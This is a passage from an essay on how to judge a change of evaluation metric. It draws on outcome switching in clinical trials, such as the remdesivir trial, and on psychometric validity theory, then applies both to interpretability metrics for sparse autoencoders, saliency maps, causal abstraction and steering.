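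These counts do not show that the researchers switched outcomes to get better results, and the COMPare team made no claim about motives. For evidence on whether switching is biased, they cite a 2015 review of earlier studies, which found that switching favored statistically significant outcomes in about half the trials where this could be checked.

The COMPare team sent the five journals 58 letters of correction, and the journals published 23. Two of them, the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA*, published none. Some of the disagreement was about the word "before". In a companion paper, Goldacre and colleagues report that researchers defending their trials took it to mean before anyone broke the blinding, whereas CONSORT uses the start of the trial as the cutoff. The looser reading is defensible if the blinding was sound, but readers can judge that only if the paper mentions the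 change. The COMPare team disclosed that it had itself added two outcomes at the end of its study.

### The remdesivir trial

ACTT-1, a US government trial of the antiviral drug remdesivir, began enrolling hospitalized Covid-19 patients in February 2020. Its primary outcome was each patient's condition on day 15, rated on a scale from full recovery to death. During the trial, the researchers changed the primary outcome to time to recovery within 28 days. Critics noticed the change when the researchers announced a positive result at the end of April. KevinMD's *Are there reasons to doubt remdesivir* (2020), an opinion piece by a critic of the trial, objected, "You can't move the goalposts. That's not science."

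Beigel and colleagues (2020) answered all of Evans's questions in their preliminary report. Statisticians working on the trial proposed the change on March 22, when 72 of the eventual 1,063 patients had enrolled. They did not know who was receiving the drug and had seen no outcome data, and no interim results existed. Information from outside the trial prompted the proposal. Lori Dodd, one of the statisticians, told the Office of NIH History (2022) that they had borrowed the original outcome from influenza research, and that reports from China then showed Covid-19 lasting much longer than expected. Measuring patients on a single day could therefore miss a real benefit.

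The researchers finalized the change on April 2, but KQED's *Remdesivir* reports that it did not appear on the public registry until April 16. The late posting made a legitimate decision look improper to people who compared versions of the registry and saw that the primary outcome had changed about two weeks before the announcement.

The researchers also kept the old outcome and reported it. *Remdesivir for the Treatment of Covid-19*, by Beigel, Tomashek and colleagues, gives the final results. The median recovery time was 10 days with remdesivir and 15 with placebo. On the original day-15 measure, the odds of being in a better condition were 1.5 times as high with the drug (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 1.9). The trial would have succeeded on either measure, so its success did not depend on the change. The researchers could not have known that in March, and the change would have been just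 as legitimate if the old measure had shown no benefit.

Other critics told the health news outlet STAT that the trial should have measured deaths. By day 29, 11.4% of patients on remdesivir and 15.2% on placebo had died, a difference that was not statistically significant. This complaint is serious, but it would apply equally if the researchers had chosen recovery time on the first day of the trial.

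Even a change prompted by outside information can raise the risk of a false positive. Yarahmadi, Dodd and colleagues (2025), in *Group‐Sequential Designs With an Externally‐Driven Change of Primary Endpoint*, consider trials in which researchers check the old outcome at intervals and stop early if it looks good. A lucky run of patients can stop the trial this way, and if the two outcomes are correlated, the same luck will make the new one look better too. In their simulated example, the correlation was about 0.7, and the new outcome had to reach a standardized score of 2.09 at the third check, instead of the 1.96 required in an ordinary single test. ACTT-1 avoided the problem because nobody had checked the data before the change. Interpretability researchers can seldom avoid it, because they have usually seen results before they change metrics. If a team has kept the best of twenty SAEs by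 reconstruction error, that choice already favors the SAE on every metric related to reconstruction.

### When the late metric is the right one

A metric chosen after the results can still be the better metric, because some flaws are only visible once people have used a method. Nobody could have tested SAEs for feature absorption, in which a latent for animals fails to fire on dogs, before somebody had trained SAEs and noticed it. A late finding can also be true. In the Physicians' Health Study, which Evans describes, aspirin seemed unlikely to reduce overall deaths, the primary outcome, but there was evidence that it prevented heart attacks. The US drug regulator refused to approve aspirin for that use because heart attacks had not been the primary outcome. Such a strict rule protects against cherry-picking, but it may also delay the use of a treatment that works.

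A team that chose its metric after seeing the results can treat that metric as a hypothesis and test it on fresh data. Evans suggests that a large trial can do this internally, using its first stage to find an outcome and only later patients to test it. A pass on the best of ten metrics favors "useful" by 2.5 to 1. If the team then fixes that metric and the method passes it again on new data, the second pass favors "useful" by the full 16 to 1, and the two passes together favor it by about 40 to 1. Preregistration, a dated public record of the plan, lets readers confirm that the team fixed the metric before the second test.

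Rerunning a test on new data usually takes far less time in interpretability research than in medicine, where a second trial can take years. Researchers can often repeat an experiment on another model within days, so a team that defends its method with a metric chosen after seeing the results has little excuse for not rerunning the test. The new data should differ from the old in ways that test the team's claim. Running the same SAE on a different sample of text tests whether the score was noise in the first sample, but not whether the method works on other models or concepts. If the claim is about SAEs in general, the team should train new ones.

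Fresh data protect against lucky results, but not against a metric that favors a method for other reasons. Suppose an automated interpretability score is high for any latent that fires on a single word, because such latents are easy to label. A method that produces many of them will score well on every new model, even if it reveals little about how the model works.

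## Check the argument: what measurement theory asks of a new metric

A team can choose its metric before seeing any results, repeat the test on fresh data, and still measure the wrong thing, so it also needs an argument that the score reflects the property it cares about. Psychologists have worked on such arguments for about seventy years, because they too measure things nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety and intelligence.

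### Where a construct gets its meaning

An employer who gives applicants a block puzzle only has to know whether the scores predict how well people do the job. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) deals with the harder case, in which researchers have no outcome that they accept as a full definition of the property they want to measure. They then have to assess construct validity, the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of that property.

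They give the example of a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. A researcher who claims only this correlation doesn't need to defend an interpretation of the test. But if the researcher says the test measures proneness to anxiety, someone else can say it measures academic ambition. If it measures anxiety, scores should also rise with friends' ratings of how tense a student is, and patients with anxiety disorders should score higher than other people. If it measures ambition, scores should be related to career aims and social class. In the example, only the relations predicted by the anxiety interpretation hold, so that interpretation is better.

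Cronbach and Meehl call the expected relations around a construct its nomological network. On their account, researchers explain what a construct such as anxiety is by stating the laws in which it occurs, and at least some of those laws must involve something observable.

A claim that a score measures how well an SAE reveals a model's concepts needs a network too. For example, people who read the SAE's labels should predict the model's behavior better, and changing a latent should change the model's output on the concept in its label. If proponents cannot name any such relation, "reveals a model's concepts" is only another name for the score.

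Even psychologists seldom meet this standard. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few of them follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, and that the construct validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown. Interpretability researchers are not unusual in falling short, but a team that asks others to drop an established metric should expect to be held to this standard.

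### What a failed prediction permits

When the data contradict a prediction, Cronbach and Meehl see three possible explanations. The test may not measure the construct, the theory around the construct may be wrong, or the experiment may have been a poor test of the prediction. This is the Duhem problem narrowed to three possibilities. They leave the choice to the researcher and call it a gamble about where to put effort, but they attach a requirement to each option. A researcher who keeps the construct and rescores the test has in effect made a new test, which "requires validation by means of a fresh body of data". A researcher who keeps the test and revises the theory also needs fresh data, normally before publishing the revision, because the revised theory may only fit the peculiarities of the first sample.

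They count revising the network as redefining the construct, even if the construct's name stays the same. The team that scored words by their importance, for example, set out to find "the words the classifier relied on". Suppose it now says it meant the words that matter as long as the text stays grammatical. The old definition implied that deleting an important word would change the output, while the new one implies only that replacing it with a plausible alternative would. The new definition may well be better, but the team cannot confirm it with the texts that prompted it.

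If a specific fault in the procedure probably caused the failure, Cronbach and Meehl tell the researcher to run a proper study, "meanwhile making no report". This advice is outdated, because a team that followed it after every disappointing result would hide the failures that readers need to count. For tests that people already use, Cronbach and Meehl want negative evidence published as a "stop sign". Most interpretability metrics are public from the start, so this stricter rule suits them better.

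When a prediction fails, how much to doubt the metric depends on the earlier evidence. The failure counts mainly against the metric if the theory is very well confirmed, and mainly against the theory if the metric has a long record of success. Cronbach and Meehl thought most of psychology lay between these extremes, and most interpretability research does too.

### Improving an instrument without a standard

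A defender of an old metric may object that nobody can validate a new one without already knowing the right answers. *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment* (Hathcoat, 2013) illustrates the difficulty with an example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. To check whether sorting apples by color separates the good from the bad, someone must already know which apples are good. Knowing that takes another criterion, which would also need checking.

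The history of the thermometer shows how a new measure can replace the standard it was first judged by. Cronbach and Meehl point out that people first judged temperature by touch, and took an interest in the mercury column because it rose and fell roughly as things felt hotter and colder. But observers agreed well on its readings, and it showed clearer regularities, such as samples of the same material melting at nearly the same reading. Later, the kinetic theory of heat explained why mercury expands. By then touch, the original standard, had become a minor and unreliable source of evidence.

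The philosopher Hasok Chang tells this history in his book *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Physicists wanted to know whether mercury expands evenly as temperature rises, but to check that they needed a thermometer they already trusted. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault used a weaker requirement, that thermometers of the same type should agree with each other. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed much better, even when he varied the density of the air inside. Regnault could therefore find fault with an instrument without knowing the true temperature. Agreement did not prove that air thermometers were accurate, since instruments of one type can share an error. Chang calls the overall process epistemic iteration, in which researchers start from an imperfect standard and use what they learn with it to correct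 it.

Interpretability researchers can start from human judgments of obvious cases. Nearly everyone would agree that a latent active only on Arabic text is easier to interpret than one active on a jumble of unrelated words. A new metric should reproduce most such judgments. Where it doesn't, it should have some other advantage, such as better predictions of what happens when researchers intervene on the model. Regnault's test also applies here. If a score depends on a language model as judge, researchers can recompute it with a different judge. If the ranking of methods changes, the score is a poor basis for choosing between them, whatever the true ranking is.

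People stopped relying on touch as the standard for temperature only after thermometers had reproduced most of the correct judgments they made by touch. A team that wants to drop a metric just after its method has failed on it should likewise explain why the old metric seemed to work in the cases where it did.

### Agreement with other measures, and difference from them

Psychologists used to defend a new test by showing that it correlated with an existing one. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) argued that they need discriminant evidence as well as this convergent evidence. Convergent evidence shows that a measure agrees with other measures of the same construct, preferably ones that work very differently. Discriminant evidence shows that it does not agree too closely with measures of other things.

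Both kinds matter because every score depends partly on the property being measured and partly on the method. Campbell and Fiske cite a 1937 study of drives in animals. Hunger measured with an activity wheel correlated at 0.87 with thirst measured on the same wheel, but at only 0.48 with hunger measured in an obstruction box. Much of the wheel score evidently reflected the method, perhaps how much each animal liked to run.

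Their classic case of a failed construct is social intelligence. A psychologist had given people three tests of it, based on memory, comprehension and vocabulary, along with three matching tests of ordinary mental alertness. The social intelligence tests correlated with each other at 0.30, 0.23 and 0.31, averaging 0.28. Correlations between social intelligence tests and alertness tests of a different type averaged 0.33. Because the social intelligence tests correlated slightly more strongly with measures of something else than with one another, the results gave no reason to think that social intelligence was a separate ability. The first three correlations, seen alone, might have been taken as modest support for it.

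Suppose a team proposes a score for how well a latent matches a single concept, and reports that it correlates at 0.7 with an existing automated interpretability score. If both scores come from a language model that judges examples, the correlation may mostly reflect what language models can easily describe. A correlation of 0.5 with the results of an intervention on the model being studied could be better evidence for the new score, because the two measurements have so little else in common that could explain the correlation.

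The team should also name something its score ought not to track, such as how often a latent fires. Cronbach and Meehl point out that if a construct is by definition independent of some property, and the score correlates with that property at r, then at least r² of the score's reliable variation is irrelevant to the construct. For example, if creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with knowledge of arithmetic, then at least 16% of the test's reliable variation is irrelevant to creativity. At a correlation of 0.9, the irrelevant share would be at least 81%, and the score would add little to a direct measure of the other property.

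Methods for finding circuits can be compared in a similar way. *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens* works through an example in which one method uses only a model's weights and another uses activation patching. Of the components that at least one method finds, both find 61%. Because the methods rest on different assumptions, the guide treats these shared components as the more secure part of the finding and the other 39% as a measure of what remains uncertain.

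### What else can move the score

*Validity of Psychological Assessment*, a 1995 paper by the psychologist Samuel Messick, sorts the ways a test score can mislead into two groups. A test may leave out important parts of the construct, which Messick calls construct underrepresentation. It may also measure something outside the construct, which he calls construct-irrelevant variance. Most tests have both problems to some degree.

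Reconstruction error underrepresents what people want from an SAE, because it does not measure whether latents match concepts. Irrelevant variance can raise or lower scores. A history exam written in difficult prose gives poor readers lower marks than their knowledge of history deserves, and a reading test on a passage that some pupils already know gives those pupils higher marks than they deserve. The word-importance team blamed its low correlation on garbled text, which is a claim of irrelevant difficulty. Automated interpretability scores give single-word latents an irrelevant advantage.

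People can reasonably disagree about what is irrelevant. Messick's example is skill in explaining mathematical ideas, which contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of the broader ability that American mathematics teachers call mathematical power. A team can exploit this by broadening the construct to include whatever its method does well, so a judge should hold the team to the construct it named at the start.

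Coaching is a practical way to find irrelevant variance. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, pupils receive lessons before a test of intellectual ability. If the lessons improve both their test scores and their performance in school, the test has some validity, but if only the scores improve, it has little. Interpretability researchers routinely coach their methods by tuning them to a metric. To check a proposed metric, they can train an SAE to maximize it and then evaluate that SAE on measures it was not trained on. If the score rises but those measures do not improve, the score reflects something other than the capability.

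### From the score to its use

Kane (1990) argues in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* that how much evidence a team needs depends on what it wants to conclude. Kane asks researchers to write out each inference that leads from the score to its intended use, then find evidence for each. Hathcoat illustrates the approach with twenty questions on statistical hypothesis testing. A teacher who treats the scores as a record of what students learned in one course mainly has to check that the questions match the syllabus. The teacher needs much stronger evidence to treat the scores as a measure of aptitude for statistics, or to use them to decide who may enter a degree program.

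A team that cites a high automated interpretability score as a reason to trust an SAE for safety work relies on a longer chain of inferences. It assumes that the sampled latents are representative of the rest, that a label that predicts when a latent fires also describes what the latent represents, that correct labels let a person understand what the model is doing, and that this understanding helps catch dangerous behavior. The score is direct evidence for only the beginning of this chain. Someone who only wants to find odd patterns in a dataset needs far fewer of these inferences and therefore less evidence.

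Interpretability papers seldom set out such a chain. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined ten well-known papers and found none with a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. One assumption that usually goes unstated is "metric sufficiency", meaning that the scored behavior reflects the causal property of interest. Five of the ten papers treated a good score on faithfulness or a similar metric as support for a causal claim without separating the two, and another three did so partly. Lin and Liu picked the papers by hand, so the counts are weak evidence about the field as a whole. They also report that none of thirty further papers had such a section, but the coders in that check worked from abstracts and basic details, so they would have missed a section deep in the paper.

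Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, hold that a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. They reject the idea that validity depends on how good the argument for it is. A thermometer is valid because heat makes the mercury rise, and it would be valid even if nobody had collected any evidence. Hathcoat describes their example of a test in which children predict which way a balance will tip. Psychologists have theories about the strategies children use at different ages, so they can design problems that a child using a particular strategy will get wrong. They know how the attribute should produce the answers before they give anyone the test.

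The two views diverge over a metric that is supposed to count how many of a model's true features an SAE has found. For Borsboom and colleagues, the metric can be valid only if the model has true features, which many interpretability researchers doubt. Kane's approach leaves that question open, provided the team claims only that high-scoring SAEs are more useful for some stated purpose. Hathcoat notes that Borsboom offers few details on how to establish the causal claim, which makes his standard hard to apply alone. But his standard, unlike Kane's, requires a causal explanation. A team that can explain how the capability would produce a higher score has a reason to expect the connection to last, whereas a bare correlation may disappear once people start tuning their methods to the metric.

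Whichever view the team takes, other people must be able to follow the argument. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one psychologist who uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another who includes repressed hostility. The same evidence can persuade the second that a test measures aggressiveness and persuade the first that it does not. They conclude that researchers must state their theory clearly enough for others to accept or reject it, and that anyone who rejects the theory may also reject the validation. The same disagreement arises over "interpretability" between someone who wants to know a model's true algorithm and someone who wants a useful tool.

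### Questions to put to a proposed metric

These ideas lead to five questions for anyone proposing a new metric.

1. **What capability should the score reflect, and for what use?** "Interpretability" is too vague. "People who read the labels can predict the model's answers" is specific enough to be wrong.
2. **Why would a method with more of this capability score higher?** The proponents should be able to describe the mechanism. They can test it by damaging a method on purpose, for instance by shuffling its labels, and checking that the score falls.
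3. **What else could raise or lower the score?** A good exercise is to think of the cheapest way to get a high score without the capability, and then try it.
4. **What should the score agree with, and what should it differ from?** The proponents should name at least one measure of each kind before computing any correlations.
5. **Could a critic of the favored method accept the argument?** One way to check is to rewrite it with the names of the methods swapped and see whether any step fails.

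The proponents should answer the same questions for the old metric. Every metric has flaws, so a flaw in the old metric does not justify replacing it with a worse one.

### An example: weighting interpretability scores by frequency

Researchers usually summarize an SAE's interpretability by scoring a sample of its latents and taking the plain average. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argue that this can be misleading, because a latent that fires all the time counts no more than one that hardly ever fires. They recommend also reporting an average that weights each latent by its frequency:

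weighted mean = Σ fᵢsᵢ / Σ fᵢ

Here sᵢ is the interpretability score of latent i and fᵢ is the share of tokens on which it fires. Take an imaginary SAE with 100 latents:

| Latents | Fire on | Score | Share of weight, plain mean | Share of weight, weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% of tokens | 0.2 | 10% | 98% |
| 90 | 0.1% of tokens | 0.9 | 90% | 2% |

The plain mean is (10 × 0.2 + 90 × 0.9) / 100, or 0.83. For the weighted mean, the frequent latents have a total weight of 10 × 0.5 = 5 and the rare ones 90 × 0.001 = 0.09. The weighted mean is therefore (5 × 0.2 + 0.09 × 0.9) / 5.09, or about 0.21, which makes the same SAE look poor instead of excellent.

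Smith and colleagues want someone who runs ordinary text through the model to be able to make sense of the latents that are active. The weighted mean reflects this directly, because it is the expected score of a latent picked at random from all the occasions on which any latent fires. In the imaginary SAE, about five latents are active on a typical token, and nearly all of them are uninterpretable.

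They also describe an SAE built to inflate the plain mean. A few of its latents, just enough to carry all the information in the activations, do the reconstruction but are meaningless to a reader. All the others detect particular pairs of adjacent tokens, which are trivial to label. With enough of these, the plain mean becomes very high, though the SAE explains almost nothing about the model. Splitting latents also raises the plain mean. If each of the 90 rare latents in the example split into ten rarer ones with the same score, and no two of the ten fired together, the plain mean would rise from 0.83 to 0.89. The weighted mean would stay at 0.21 because the pieces would have the same total frequency as before.

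The argument doesn't depend on who built the SAE or on any particular design, and every step would be just as sound if the new average had made the team's own SAEs look worse.

The frequency-weighted mean made one of Smith and colleagues' own SAEs look better. They were testing a version of JumpReLU, an SAE design they had introduced earlier, modified to penalize latents that fire very often. On the plain mean there was no clear pattern, and the JumpReLU versions were slightly behind two other designs, Gated and TopK. On the weighted mean the modified version tended to beat standard JumpReLU, although Gated SAEs still scored best when few latents were active at a time. The team had just suppressed frequent latents and could easily have guessed that a frequency-weighted score would favor the result, so this choice of metric does poorly on timing. The modified SAE's good score is therefore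 weak evidence that the modification is an improvement. The case for the weighting doesn't rely on that score, so it is unaffected. Smith and colleagues were also open about the change. They reported both averages, acknowledged that they had previously sampled latents uniformly, and said they were unsure whether the modified SAE was better.

The argument supports the weighted mean only for the use it describes. Someone else might want an SAE to find a latent for nerve agents, which would almost never fire on ordinary text. That person cares mostly about rare latents, and the weighted mean gives them almost no weight. Raising the scores of all 90 rare latents in the example from 0.9 to a perfect 1.0 would increase the weighted mean by less than 0.002. The plain mean is better for this use, and a score computed only on rare latents would be better still.

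A commenter on the post raised a different problem, which is that frequent latents may look meaningless one at a time because several together represent something with more than one dimension. Their low scores would then be a case of Messick's irrelevant difficulty, and an SAE that broke them into rarer, easier pieces could score higher while describing the model less accurately. Smith and colleagues agreed that this was plausible. The weighting cannot fix this problem, because it changes only how much each latent counts toward the average and leaves the latent's own score as it was.

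## How common interpretability metrics have done under these checks

Most metrics that interpretability researchers rely on have done badly on at least one of these checks, so a team that wants to replace a metric can often cite a published study of that metric's flaws. But each study supports only some replacements, and several support changes that would make the team's own method look worse.

### The dispute over saliency maps

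A saliency map colors the pixels of an image by how much they mattered to a classifier's decision. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how strongly the classifier's output responds to a small change in each pixel. By 2018 there were many variants, and researchers often chose between them by eye. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) warned that choosing by eye is unreliable, because an edge detector, which uses no information about the classifier, produces pictures very similar to some saliency maps.

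"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" proposes two tests for maps that highlight the pixels most relevant to an image classifier's output. The first replaces the classifier's learned weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down, and compares each new map with the original. The second trains the classifier on shuffled labels until it has memorized over 95% of them, then compares its maps with those of a normally trained classifier. A map that explains what the classifier learned should change a great deal in both tests. Gradient maps did, but maps from Guided BackProp, which computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, stayed almost the same however many layers were random.

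The first technical objection concerned integrated gradients, a method that multiplies each pixel's difference from a baseline image, usually a black one, by an average gradient. A workshop paper by the same team, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), had reported that random networks produce explanations similar to those of trained ones. In *A Note about*, a short reply to the workshop paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) attributed the similarity to the team's decisions to drop the signs of the pixel scores and to count black pixels. Nearly 80% of a typical image of a handwritten digit is black, and integrated gradients gives those pixels a score of zero for any network. Shared zeros raise a rank correlation, and two lists that are otherwise random but share zeros in half their positions correlate at more than 0.8. Removing the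 black pixels lowered the correlation between the trained and random networks' scores to about 0.4, and restoring the signs lowered it to 0.

Sundararajan and Taly had a stake in the result because they had helped invent integrated gradients, but their point about shared zeros holds for any method, and anyone can check it with random numbers. Adebayo and colleagues later reported correlations both with and without signs in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The signed correlation for integrated gradients dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, while the unsigned one stayed high, and a reader could still make out the bird in the picture. The signed correlation is the better metric for people who compute with the scores, and the unsigned one is better for people who look at the picture, because it reflects how the picture may mislead them.

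Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of task had distorted the results of these checks. If an image contains only a digit, maps for a trained and a random network may both highlight the digit because there is nothing else to highlight. They designed tasks with a known right answer, such as pairs of photographs in which only one determines the label. On these tasks, Guided BackProp's maps for trained and random networks looked clearly different, and the trained network's maps highlighted the correct object. Their evidence is a set of example maps, but a few clear differences are enough to refute the claim that Guided BackProp does not depend on the model.

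Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that pure noise gets nearly the best possible score. One measure of similarity between two maps A and B, called SSIM, contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two unrelated noise maps have a covariance of zero. If both variances are 1 and C is 0.01, the factor is 0.01/2.01, or 0.005, which counts as an excellent result because the map "changed" completely. Binder and colleagues also explain why an accurate map should not change completely. If the lower layers of a network do not respond to the surface of a lake, no set of weights above them can make the output depend on it, so a correct map leaves the lake blank both before and after the upper layers become random.

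The checks can still rule out a method whose maps never change on any task, but they don't justify ranking the methods whose maps do change. A team whose method ranked low can therefore reasonably ask for another metric. Binder and colleagues compared the ranking with an occlusion test, in which they blurred the regions a map marks as important and measured how the prediction changed. Guided BackProp and layer-wise relevance propagation both did well on this test. Several of the researchers had helped develop layer-wise relevance propagation, so their case for occlusion needs a separate defense. Their argument about noise doesn't need one, because it is simple arithmetic.

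### Trained models against random ones

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis at the time found places in its brain whose activity predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a similar result for language models. The researchers randomized the weights of the language model BERT and ran 300 sentences from movie reviews through it. Several directions in its activations correlated significantly with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment better than chance. This is possible because a random network still produces different activations for different words, and the words indicate the sentiment.

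They recommend running every method on a copy of the model with random weights and treating the result as the null hypothesis. If a probe is 80% accurate on the trained model and 70% on the random copy, where guessing would give 50%, training accounts for only 10 of the 30 points above chance. When they applied this control to probing, some discoveries disappeared and the remaining effects became much smaller. They still call the control "a very low bar", because several incompatible explanations can all do better on the trained model than on a random one.

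Automated interpretability scores often fail even this check. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomized copies of them. Some copies had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. A judge model then read a label for each latent and decided whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones where the latent had fired. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced the input for each token with fresh noise every time the token appeared. Scores fell to near chance, which shows that the metric can give low scores even though it does not do so for random models.

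The overlap was weaker in small models, where random copies scored relatively low. Other researchers had found that the scores do distinguish trained single-layer models from random ones. The overlap result also comes from one family of models and one text dataset.

Heap and colleagues found a likely reason for the overlap. Latents from random models tended to fire on one or a few tokens, which makes them easy to label. The researchers used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread across different tokens. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models but not in those of random models. This supports the suspicion that automated scoring favors latents for single words.

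Entropy is not a good replacement for the interpretability score, though, because the noise control also had high entropy. A latent that fires on arbitrary tokens would look abstract by that measure. The findings justify keeping the old score, reporting the random copy's score beside it, and adding entropy as a second measure. A defender of the old score could answer that the SAE correctly describes simple processing in the random network, which Heap and colleagues accept is possible. But then a high score could no longer be cited as evidence of what a model learned in training.

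In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized parts of the SAE and left the model unchanged. Before that, they tested four SAE designs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known feature directions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them very common features.

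An SAE can reconstruct well with so few features because the common ones account for most of what it has to reconstruct. With the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues chose, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature activations. Designs that differed about fivefold in how many features they recovered had the same explained variance, so it is a poor basis for choosing between them. The artificial features were independent of one another, unlike real features.

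The second test, on the language model Gemma 2 2B, used SAEs with some parts fixed at or near their random starting values. Each latent has a direction, which the SAE adds to its reconstruction when the latent is active. In the "soft-frozen" version, every direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.

| Metric | Fully trained SAE | Soft-frozen SAE |
|---|---|---|
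| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing (best single latent) | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact while leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The soft-frozen SAE is less random than it sounds. Its cosine limit of 0.8 lets each direction turn by up to 37 degrees. In this model's 2,304-dimensional space, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, but a direction that starts at right angles to a feature and turns 37 degrees toward it reaches 0.6. The encoder, which determines when each latent fires, was also free to learn. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, explained variance dropped to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6. Fixing the encoder instead gave 0.60 and 0.63. Three of the four metrics therefore reward some learning.

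Sparse probing is the exception. At one sparsity level, the best single latent classified texts with an accuracy of 0.70 in the trained SAE, 0.70 in an SAE with random directions and 0.65 in one with a random encoder. Guessing gives 0.50, so the SAE with a random encoder, whose latents fire in response to random patterns, achieved three quarters of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance.

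Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs. Their results justify reporting each score as a margin over the frozen versions, and no longer treating a good sparse probing score as proof that an SAE has found the model's features. Both changes make the tests harder for SAEs to pass. Citing the study to dismiss an SAE's bad score would be a misuse, because it showed that SAEs can score well too easily, not that good SAEs score badly.

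### Alignment scores and flexible maps

Random models can also get perfect scores on a causal metric. In causal abstraction, researchers propose a simple algorithm and test whether a network implements it. One test uses sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct next word is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, recording whether the two names come in the same order the second time (ABAB) or the reverse (ABBA). If the network uses this variable, copying its value from one sentence into another should change the answer as the algorithm predicts.

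To find where the network keeps the variable, researchers train an alignment map φ, an invertible function that rearranges the activations so that the variable sits in a few known positions. They then compute

h′ = φ⁻¹(swap(φ(h₁), φ(h₂)))

Here h₁ and h₂ are the activations for the two sentences, and "swap" overwrites the chosen positions of h₁ with those of h₂. The network then continues from h′. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of cases in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's prediction.

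Most researchers use linear maps, although the definition of causal abstraction does not require them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, tried non-linear ones. On Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task, non-linear maps reached 100% on held-out sentences. On a small random network with a different task, they reached over 80%. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only once the 410-million-parameter model had finished training.

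Sutter and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a perfect map exists between any algorithm and any network that solves the task. The key assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations at every layer. A complex enough map can then identify the input from the activations and rearrange them to produce whatever answer the algorithm requires. In that case, computation done by the map is attributed to the network. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find such a map, and in one of their experiments even the flexible map stayed at about 50%.

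This result justifies fixing the type of map before the test and reporting its score on a random copy of the model. A team whose algorithm scores poorly with linear maps may be right that the network stores the variable non-linearly, since researchers have found several non-linear representations. But a flexible enough map could produce a high score even if the team were wrong, so the team can use the new map only if the trained model scores clearly higher than the random one with it. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be, and they note that researchers never settled the same question about probes.

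### Whether a better score means better use

A metric may separate trained models from random ones and still be a poor guide to which method to use. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested this for steering. They trained 90 SAEs across three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. They took each SAE's automated interpretability score from SAEBench and its steering score from AxBench, a set of steering tests. In AxBench, a judge model rates the steered text from 0 to 2 on whether it contains the intended concept, follows the instruction, and is fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero.

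The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the SAEs' interpretability and steering scores was 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.42. The SAE with the higher interpretability score also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Some of this reflects sparsity, which can affect both scores. Among SAEs with similar sparsity, the average correlation was 0.17, and its confidence interval included zero. Correlations within these groups ranged from 0.54 for the sparsest SAEs to −0.22 for some of the densest, but these figures are rough because each group had only 15 SAEs.

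Even the weak overall correlation may be inflated, because language models assign both scores and the steering judge looks for the concept named in the latent's label, so a wrong label can lower both at once. Wang and colleagues then kept only the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. These latents steered about 53% better than those chosen by the best earlier method, but the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to about zero.

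Someone who wants an SAE for steering should therefore measure steering directly. This change of metric is justified for steering whether the SAE's interpretability score is good or bad. Wang and colleagues did not test other uses, such as helping people browse a dataset, so this gives no reason to drop the interpretability score for those.

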